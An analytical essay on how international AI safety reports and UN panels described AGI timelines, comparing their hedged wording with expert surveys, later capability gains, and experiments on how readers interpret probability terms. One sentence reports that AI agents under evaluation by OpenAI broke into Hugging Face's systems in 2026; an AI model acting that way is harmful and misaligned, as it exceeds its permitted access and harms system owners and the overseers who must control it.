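Neither objection was about timelines, which is some evidence that the other 31 members were content with how the report described the pace of progress. The Panel included nominees from the United States and China, and none of them found the passage misleading enough to insist on a public note. If Bengio's team had predicted AGI by 2030, or ruled it out, at least one member would probably have objected.

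But the page recorded objections to the text, and the text was vague enough to be very easy to accept. A member who expected AGI within five years and a member who thought it was a fantasy could both approve a sentence stating that experts supported the possibility of slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress. The lack of objections is therefore very weak evidence of what members expected.

Members who did object may also have stayed quiet because they had won a change in the wording earlier, or because they decided that complaining publicly as their government's nominee wasn't worth the trouble. Suppose five members disliked the passage on progress, and each independently had a 10% chance of asking for a note. The chance that none would ask is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each had a 50% chance of asking, it would be only about 3%. Nobody outside the process knows which figure is closer to the truth.

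The tables of contents in the 2025 and 2026 editions do not list a "Differing views" page. The original rules also allowed dissent in footnotes, so the missing page does not prove that everyone agreed. In 2025 the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", repeating a phrase from the interim report. That statement does not identify the questions or who took each side.

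### Who was in the room

Bengio excluded company representatives in 2024, but governments chose the Panel's members, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group. Still, the companies building the most advanced systems had no formal part in the work. In a note at the end of the interim report, Bengio acknowledged that these companies had driven most of the recent progress and invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

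Bengio listed 14 companies among the reviewers of the first full edition, published in 2025, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI, whose o3 results made the report partly out of date before it appeared, was not listed. The 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists 18 companies, including OpenAI but not Zhipu, a Chinese developer that reviewed the 2025 edition.

Excluding companies from writing the assessments makes them less informative about timelines, because company staff know how well unreleased models perform, which may be the best evidence about the next year of progress. Staff also have obvious reasons to distort what they report, since predictions of rapid progress attract investors and reassurance about risks may discourage regulators. Letting them review drafts without writing them is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't give readers their private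 evidence. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, pointed out that the UK-led process relied on published sources and had no way to use secret or proprietary data.

The 2026 writing group included people on different sides of the debate. Sayash Kapoor has argued that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, while Tom Davidson has argued that AI could greatly speed up its own development. Both are in the list of contributors, but the text does not name the people it calls "some experts" and "others".

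The 2026 edition lists no nominee from the United States. The list of nominees begins with the word "including", so it might be incomplete, but this is unlikely because its 29 countries and three international organisations fit the description "over 30 countries and international organisations". The 29 are the countries from the 2025 edition minus the United States. As late as October 2025, Bengio and colleagues still described the Panel as representing 30 countries.

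The United States almost certainly had no listed nominee by February 2026, but this doesn't show that it refused to back the report. The 2026 edition gives no reason for the absence, and nominating someone was never an endorsement, since the reports state that they do not represent the views of the governments that supported them. The absence probably made little difference to the wording on timelines, because nominees only advised. It may have mattered more for the report's audience, because members of Bengio's panel were also expected to share and promote the findings in their own countries, and without a nominee the United States had nobody in that role.

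### Broad agreement at the UN

The UN bodies dealt with disagreement among their members by describing the extent of their agreement. The UN Advisory Body described its 2024 report as a majority consensus. The body had 39 members, so a majority could mean anywhere from 20 to 38 of them.

The UN Scientific Panel used the phrase "broad consensus" in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's members serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over the content, so governments did not approve the text. No member had to endorse every point, and their agreement was "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning not unanimous.

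A disclaimer like this lets 40 people from very different fields publish quickly, but it applies equally to the whole document. Readers cannot tell whether all 40 members supported the list of stages ending in self-improving agents or ten of them thought it was speculation. The members' mandate was to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and their own disagreements were the easiest for them to document.

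In May 2025, before the General Assembly created the panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended notes of dissenting opinions, which would have made such differences visible. It also proposed an Advisory Council that could amend the report's language, with each amendment needing a two-thirds vote. The council would aim for consensus on the final report but could approve it by the same majority. A single government can hold out under a consensus rule until the others soften a sentence, but it would need allies under a two-thirds rule. Readers could still learn the losing side's views from the notes of dissent. The proposal's weakness is that a large enough group of governments could rewrite scientific findings they disliked.

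### Do consensus reports play down extremes?

Critics of the IPCC have long argued that its search for agreement hides the worst possibilities. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues used sea level as their main example. The IPCC's summary that year projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. It left out the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster, because scientists had no agreed way to estimate the effect. Oppenheimer and colleagues worried that policymakers would remember only the numbers, without this omission. They wanted the IPCC to explore extreme possibilities even when experts could not agree about them.

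In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse and colleagues found that IPCC scientists had underestimated several effects of global warming and overestimated effects less often. They suggested that this was partly due to scientific culture. Scientists value restraint, scepticism and moderation, so they may demand more evidence for an alarming claim than for a reassuring one. If this is right, the bias would remain even if governments took no part in the drafting.

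There are good replies to both. The IPCC had not concealed the problem with ice sheets. Its 2007 summary stated that scientists understood ice sheets too poorly to give a best estimate or an upper limit for sea-level rise, and it's hard to blame the IPCC for refusing to invent one. A collection of underestimates suggests a bias toward "least drama", but it can't establish a general one unless somebody chooses the predictions without knowing how they turned out. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that some predictions had been too dramatic.

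The charge applies only partly to the AI reports. The interim report and both full editions in Bengio's series mention extremely rapid or dramatically faster progress in their summaries but omit its probability, which is a different failing. Officials could have assumed almost any likelihood of extremely rapid progress after reading these summaries, whereas the IPCC's range might have led them to think that a rise of more than 59 centimetres was impossible.

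Two later documents contain closer parallels. The 2026 edition included the OECD's four main scenarios but not its variants for AGI and superintelligence, and the UN Scientific Panel didn't discuss when AGI might arrive. A preference for "least drama" would produce omissions like these, but they could also have ordinary explanations, such as limited space or doubts about the definition of AGI. At least one insider thought the bias ran the other way: Seoighe complained that the interim report was too gloomy.

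The best test would be to compare drafts. If reviewers persuaded the writers to soften stronger statements about AGI in early versions, that would be good evidence of the bias. Researchers can check this for the IPCC because it publishes its drafts and review comments. Outsiders can't check it for Bengio's reports unless he or the secretariat releases the drafts and comments.

### The Carnegie proposal for two tracks

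In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School convened experts on AI and international relations to discuss what should follow the interim report. In the resulting paper, published that August, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single report could be fast, scientifically rigorous and acceptable to every government. Involving governments builds support for the findings but slows the work and lets political interests dilute the content. They thought this danger was greatest "in areas of great uncertainty, such as assigning likelihoods to future scenarios", a description that fits AGI timelines very well.

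Their solution was to have two reports:

- The UN would produce a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits every few years. Scientists and governments would write it together, roughly as they do at the IPCC.
- Independent scientists would write a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Governments might help to choose the questions but would not control the answers.

Forecasts and scenarios would belong in the independent report, where a government could not weaken a probability because it disliked the implications. The UN could then use that report as one of its sources and give the findings a political standing that scientists alone could not. Pouget and colleagues suggested three possible hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, or the International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations. They thought each had drawbacks. The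 OECD, for example, had plenty of experience with yearly technical reports, but its members are mostly rich countries and do not include China.

The proposal has a weakness on timelines. Suppose the independent report put the chance of AGI by 2035 at 40% and the UN report, after negotiation, called the date "uncertain". Officials could choose the report they preferred, much as they can now choose between the two sides of a hedged sentence. Pouget and colleagues wanted the two bodies to coordinate, for instance by sharing advisers and holding joint events, but warned that too much coordination would pressure the scientists to align their findings.

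Governments adopted only part of the plan. The independent report continued every year, with Britain still providing much of the secretariat. The UN's member states created a panel of 40 experts rather than an IPCC for AI. The experts write in a personal capacity and publish without line-by-line approval. The panel is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose drafts governments review but do not approve. Pouget and colleagues had thought that model would work less well for AI. There are now two expert-led reports, and Bengio has a leading role in both. Neither gives governments the stake in the wording that the Carnegie paper described as highly valuable, and the two teams are less independent of each other than it recommended.

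## The reports compared with expert surveys and later events

Outsiders can't read the drafts of Bengio's reports, but they can compare the published text with the dates and probabilities that experts gave in surveys, and with what AI systems have done since.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The interim report's sentence about slow, rapid or extremely rapid progress was a claim about experts' views, and good evidence on those views already existed by May 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, had come out four months earlier. Bengio's team cited it but gave none of its figures.

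In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences in the previous year. About 15% of them, 2,778 people, took part. That rate is typical for a survey of this size, though people with strong views about the future of AI may have been more likely to respond.

Grace and colleagues asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt.

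| Question | People who answered | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two dates are about 70 years apart, though they ought to be close together because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues had found similar gaps in 2016 and 2022 and don't know the cause. People who got the question about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Only people who got the question about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

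Even the format of the question affected the answers. Half of the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. Although both formats ask for the same thing, on the question about tasks the first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, while the second group put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

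The averages don't show how the disagreement was distributed. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so a 10% chance by 2027 could mean that everyone gave it 10%, or that a tenth of respondents were certain and the rest thought it impossible. The individual curves they published vary very widely, so respondents did not all give it about 10%. But the respondents didn't see themselves as divided into opposed camps. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% "a lot".

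### A panel that answers more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute, which supplied forecasts for the 2026 edition, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute started the panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. This allows it to ask the same people the same question more than once.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers one round with 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks) and 58 superforecasters. Most of the experts therefore know less about building AI than the researchers in the 2023 survey, but they take more trouble over their answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), they spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote out their reasons.

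The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that its panel made in April and May 2026. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50% and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with 2047 as the median year.

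It is easy to misread the 2050 figure as even odds of AGI by 2050. The dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, so they need multiplying by 0.8. That leaves roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s. (Multiplying one median by another is only an approximation.)

In an earlier round, panellists estimated what share of the panel would later say that each of several scenarios for 2030 had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these estimates as probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected the wording after readers objected. The estimated share and the probability can differ greatly, because an expert who is sure that progress will be slow can still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid.

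LEAP also polled the same people twice, which the safety reports did not do. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The 2026 safety report and several much stronger AI models came out between the two rounds. The experts' average rose by a fifth of a point, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

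Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public. In February 2026, its users put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, using a different definition with four conditions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, most forecasters who publish their own timelines shortened them in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them in 2025, and shortened them again in 2026.

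### Was "slow, rapid or extremely rapid" a fair summary?

The claim that researchers support the possibility of almost any speed of progress was true. Their average date for much the same event is 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question is worded.

The interim report's phrase "some experts" gave policymakers little sense of how seriously to take the shortest timelines, since it could mean a handful of eccentrics. The average forecast of more than 1,700 researchers is much harder to dismiss. They gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, only three years after the interim report came out.

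The case for leaving the figures out is better than it looks at first. An answer that shifts by decades when "tasks" becomes "occupations" is hardly a measurement. But this is an argument against printing one figure. Bengio's team could have printed both, in something like these words:

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the average forecast gave machines a 10% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about occupations instead of tasks, the dates were 2037 and 2116. The answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and AI researchers have no proven skill at forecasting.

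This is longer than the sentence in the interim report, but it would still fit in an executive summary. It covers the fast and slow ends of the range and the weakness of the evidence, and nobody on the Expert Advisory Panel would have had to endorse a date.

The 2026 edition's phrase about "little expert consensus" has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many experts hold each view. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, compares AGI to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode. Nobody would treat the lack of consensus as a reason to do nothing. Experts would lack a consensus whether 10% or 50% of them expected an explosion, but the difference would matter to a passenger. The analogy doesn't settle how much to spend, because preparing for AGI may cost much more than missing a flight.

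The panel's AGI forecasts appeared in June 2026, too late for the February edition. The next edition could include them, along with the definition of AGI and the 80% figure.

### Why a range without probabilities can hardly be scored

The Brier score is a standard measure of a forecast's accuracy. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better.

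| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| "Possible" | None | None |

One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A forecaster who says 20% about many such events will average 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, while one who always says 50% will average 0.25. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but announces f, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when f equals p.

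The first two rows of the table match the 2026 edition, in which superforecasters gave an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, of the speed of AI progress tripling over two years. The experts will have done better if this happens and the superforecasters if it doesn't, which will give some evidence about whose forecasts to trust next time.

A forecast that calls an event "possible" can't be compared with what later happens, because "possible" could mean a probability of 1% or 99%. If the event happens, the forecast's Brier score (its squared error) could be 0.98 or 0.0001. The IPCC's "likely" is also vague, but it means a probability of at least 66%, so the score would be at most 0.12 if the event happens.

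The interim report's range was also so broad that hardly anything that happened after May 2024 could have contradicted it. "Slow, rapid or extremely rapid" covers every speed except a complete standstill, and the 2026 edition covered that too by adding a plateau.

### Forecasts that could be wrong

The interim report's projection for computing power could much more easily be proved wrong. It projected that, if trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training compute by the end of 2026 as the largest models published in 2023. Common estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known of those models, at about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the projection implies between 8 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁷.

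Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, estimates that Grok 4, the largest training run it had listed, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 25 times as much as GPT-4 and below the projected range. But Grok 4 was already public in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have entered the range before the end of 2025 and passed the top of it by about the middle of 2026. The projection was therefore probably right or a little low, but there is no public confirmation because Epoch AI can count only the runs it knows about.

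The 2026 edition's forecasts for mathematics were too low. Experts gave an even chance that AI would answer 55% of a set of FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports a best score of 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The two sources may not cover exactly the same problems, but AI seems to have passed the level forecast for 2030 more than three years early.

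AI advanced faster than forecasters expected on several measures. One early result wouldn't show that the forecasts were too cautious, because outcomes should exceed a median forecast half the time, but several together are stronger evidence. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd found the same pattern in a test of competitive programming and in AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they had passed $100 billion by July.

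These misses are correlated, because a better model raises scores in both mathematics and programming and also brings in customers. A dozen wrong forecasts may therefore amount to one or two surprises. Todd also chose which forecasts to check, and had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But Todd's own forecasts are among the failures, and the article includes one prediction that forecasters got right, that AI would not yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

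In Todd's ranking of forecasters, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did better, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. On this evidence, Bengio excluded the group with the most accurate forecasts when he kept company staff out of drafting the safety reports. However, company staff have conflicts of interest, and 18 months is a short record.

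Anyone can check a numerical forecast against later events, which is not possible with a prediction of "rapid" progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits predictions that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at the testing organisation METR, made in January that year. Cotra had predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks 24 hours long half the time, with a 20% chance that the length would be less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be more than about 40. Seven weeks later, after a new model had raised the length from five hours to roughly 12, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative.

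### Snapshots that went out of date

In May 2024, Bengio's team found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. This seems to have been accurate at the time. Even late that year, leading systems could complete only half of the software tasks that take a person 18 minutes. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems, which led to the UN Scientific Panel's September brief. The finding is now badly out of date, but the break-in doesn't make it a mistake, because Bengio's team was describing the evidence in 2024 and made no prediction about 2026.

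The sentence could still have misled people. They could easily remember "no substantial evidence" as "AI can't do this", and the sentence didn't indicate how long it would stay true.

A figure in the February 2026 edition became outdated much faster. Bengio and colleagues wrote that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. If "reliably" means four times out of five, the record had risen to 1.5 hours by 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The Mythos result followed on 8 May, three months after the report was published, and at just over three hours it was six times the length in the report.

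Both results come from METR, a non-profit organisation. Most of its figures for how long tasks take humans come from skilled contractors who are new to the problem, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A "two-hour task" would therefore take a new hire two hours, but possibly much less for someone who knows the project.

By May 2026 these tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published results from a suite with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks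 that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time gives a rough idea of how quickly any such figure goes out of date. If task lengths double every d months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d). By the time the next edition of a yearly report comes out, a figure in the previous one will be about ten times too low if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and about three times too low if it is seven months, the rate used for the OECD's main scenarios.

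The doubling time also seems to be the more reliable of the two numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A task length of half an hour could therefore be anywhere from 13 to 69 minutes.

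Some doublings are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. A tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading systems passed 30 minutes around the beginning of 2025, so the doublings since then are more impressive than the same number of earlier ones.

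Outdated starting data can also make a forecast wrong. The OECD's scenarios for 2030 started from a task length of 137 minutes. In the scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 completes four-hour tasks half the time. But METR had already measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 by January 2026, before Bengio and colleagues published the scenarios, so taken literally, this scenario required AI to get worse. In the scenario where progress slows, AI in 2030 completes two-day tasks, which the OECD counts as 48 hours of work. The working week that METR reported in November 2026 is nearly as long, at about 40 hours.

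The new suite isn't strictly comparable with the old one, and the scenarios include abilities such as robotics, where AI may be far below these levels. AI could still stall or slow down by 2030, but it would do so from a much higher starting point than the one officials read about in February.

### What became of the doubts about reasoning

The sceptics in the interim report thought deep learning lacked essential parts of intelligence, including abstraction and causal reasoning. Mathematics is a good test of abstract reasoning. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worth publishing in top journals and 27 years to solve long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI Impacts, which ran that survey, ran another of over 1,000 researchers in December 2024, and according to Todd the median date for solving such a problem was about 2054.

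In September 2026, AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium Prize solution by December 2027 at 7%, a forecast that will have a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

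This refuted the sceptics' strongest claim, that systems of this kind cannot reason abstractly at the highest level. Their weaker claim, that scaling alone would not be enough, is harder to judge. Developers did keep scaling, but they also trained models to reason by rewarding correct answers, gave them more computing power for each question, and built software that lets them work as agents. Both sides can still cite these methods as support. The remark that the two views were not necessarily incompatible has probably held up better than anything else in section 2.4.

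The sceptics have a better case on work that a computer cannot mark. Rewarding correct answers works well in mathematics and programming because a computer can check them, but it is much harder to do for questions such as which research direction to choose. METR's November tests, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), included some tasks of this sort. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the resulting tests useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results did not surprise Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers of the 2026 edition.

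Epoch AI found a similar result for ordinary office work. It tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) goes further, arguing that METR's measure badly misrepresents what AI can do at work. Extrapolating from a general index of AI capabilities, Naam estimates that the best models in September 2026 would have succeeded 80% of the time on 26.7-hour test tasks. The equivalent figures from OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies are about 12 and 9 minutes, which are 133 and 177 times lower.

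Much of that gap comes from the extrapolation. METR's measurement in May was about three hours, only 15 times OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes. Some of the tasks in the companies' data may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, 12 minutes is less than the half-hour in the February report. If the companies' data are representative, the report's statement already understated AI performance on well-defined tests by the spring and still overstated it on everyday work in the autumn. The statement remained true in both cases because it referred only to "some tasks", but it did not identify those tasks for officials.

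How much this matters for AGI timelines depends on whether AI can speed up its own development without good judgement. METR examined this question at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. The 20% and 8% forecasts in the 2026 edition concerned a tripling in speed over two years. A year of doubled speed at one company doesn't settle whether that will happen, but METR's baseline was already a fast period, so 8% now looks low.

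The public can't check much of this. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen. The safety reports are based on published sources, so they will be able to cite METR's conclusion but very little of the evidence for it.

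## Experiments on how readers take hedged forecasts

No published experiment appears to have tested whether reading the AI assessments changes people's AGI timelines. The closest evidence comes from experiments on climate forecasts, official statistics and health news, mostly with students or members of the public. This evidence is still relevant to the "moved" and "muted" hypotheses, because both depend on what probability readers attach to a cautious word and how far they will revise their existing beliefs.

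### What readers take probability words to mean

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report on 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences about subjects such as heatwaves and sea level. For each, they gave the probability they thought the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group had no guidance, another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each probability term.

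| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without a number in the sentence | Median reading with a range beside the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When given no numbers, the median volunteer treated "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as the same. A quarter of the volunteers thought "very likely" meant less than 70%. Access to the definitions helped only a little, raising the share of volunteers' ranges that fell entirely within the IPCC's from 6% to 14%. Putting the numbers in the sentence itself helped more, but 41% of best estimates still fell outside the IPCC's range, down from 53%.

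The study's design may explain part of this result. To balance the terms, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four sentences, including all three with "unlikely", and some became double negatives. In one, heatwaves were very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, and anyone who missed the "not" would have given a high number. But readings did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, so double negatives probably don't explain the whole pattern. The scale may also have contributed, since people can underestimate a 95% chance by much more than they can overestimate it.

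The pattern has held up in larger samples. According to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014), the researchers found it again in 2012 with a nationally representative sample of Americans. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, then covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu's later summary of that work, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), gives the total as almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding numbers to the words brought the readings closer to the IPCC's meaning and made them more similar across languages, which would be useful for any report that governments read in translation.

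Budescu partly blames the IPCC's definitions, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than most people's everyday use of those words. He and his colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans used the terms. These matched about 40% of the readings by British and Australian participants, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Other organisations have similar problems. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that official dictionaries of probability words vary greatly and that researchers have tested only a few of them.

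For AI, the errors at the low end of the scale matter most. Suppose Bengio's team had thought there was a 5% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and had called it "very unlikely". The median volunteer in Illinois would have read that as 33%, or as 17% with the IPCC's range beside it. A government that should prepare if the chance is above 20% would have prepared if it read the phrase as 33%, but not if it read it as 17%. Hedged wording could therefore lead officials to act on a higher probability than the writers intended.

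The AI assessments mostly used even vaguer words, such as "possible", "could" and "plausible", which these experiments did not test. The assessments also described vaguer events, such as "extremely rapid progress", which is much harder to define than the events in Budescu and colleagues' study. Volunteers in that study gave "likely" a higher probability in a sentence about "the most extreme hot nights" than in one about four metres of sea-level rise. The sentences differed in other ways too, but the researchers still advised authors to define an event precisely before giving its probability.

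### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may leave out ranges because they fear looking incompetent. To test whether this fear is justified, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague statement. The difference between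 4.52 and 4.31 was small enough to be due to chance.

Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and the vague sentence lowered it by 0.55. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The range hardly changed trust in the people who produced the number, while the vague sentence lowered it by 0.21.

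The researchers then tested a live article on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about the unemployment rate. Readers who saw the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" after the headline figure of 3.9% thought the figure was slightly less certain than readers who saw it alone did, but trusted it about as much.

These figures all described the past or present, and people may be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. Their first study, with 10,519 people in 12 countries, used a current hospitalisation rate and found the same pattern with smaller effects. In the second, 2,309 people in Britain read about average daily deaths in either the past week or the coming one. For both periods, the vague sentence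 lowered trust in the number, from an average of 4.12 to 3.76, and the range did not.

Forecasting deaths one week ahead is far easier than forecasting AGI, so these experiments offer only limited evidence about AI forecasts. Everyone in them also saw a number, whereas readers of the interim report saw only a vague statement. The results do weaken one argument for leaving numbers out, which is that including them would make readers stop trusting the source.

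These experiments also suggest that readers pay little attention to how wide a range is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure, people's sense of its uncertainty did not clearly change. In the British study by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 thought it no more uncertain than people who saw 591 alone. Narrower ranges did affect the volunteers in Illinois, but Budescu and colleagues had asked them directly for the lowest and highest values, and people can apparently repeat a range correctly without feeling less sure of the central number.

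### Disagreement between experts

Much of the text on AI progress describes a dispute, and readers may treat a dispute differently from a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 papers containing 68 experiments with almost 39,000 participants. Gustafson and Rice divided the uncertainty into four types: known gaps in knowledge, quantified ranges and probabilities, the general possibility that science will change, and open disagreement among experts or in the evidence.

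Most of the harmful effects came from disagreement. In 17 of the 48 papers, disagreement lowered people's belief in a claim, their trust, their willingness to follow advice, or how sure they thought scientists were. Gustafson and Rice concluded that disagreement never had a positive effect and that quantified uncertainty never had a negative one.

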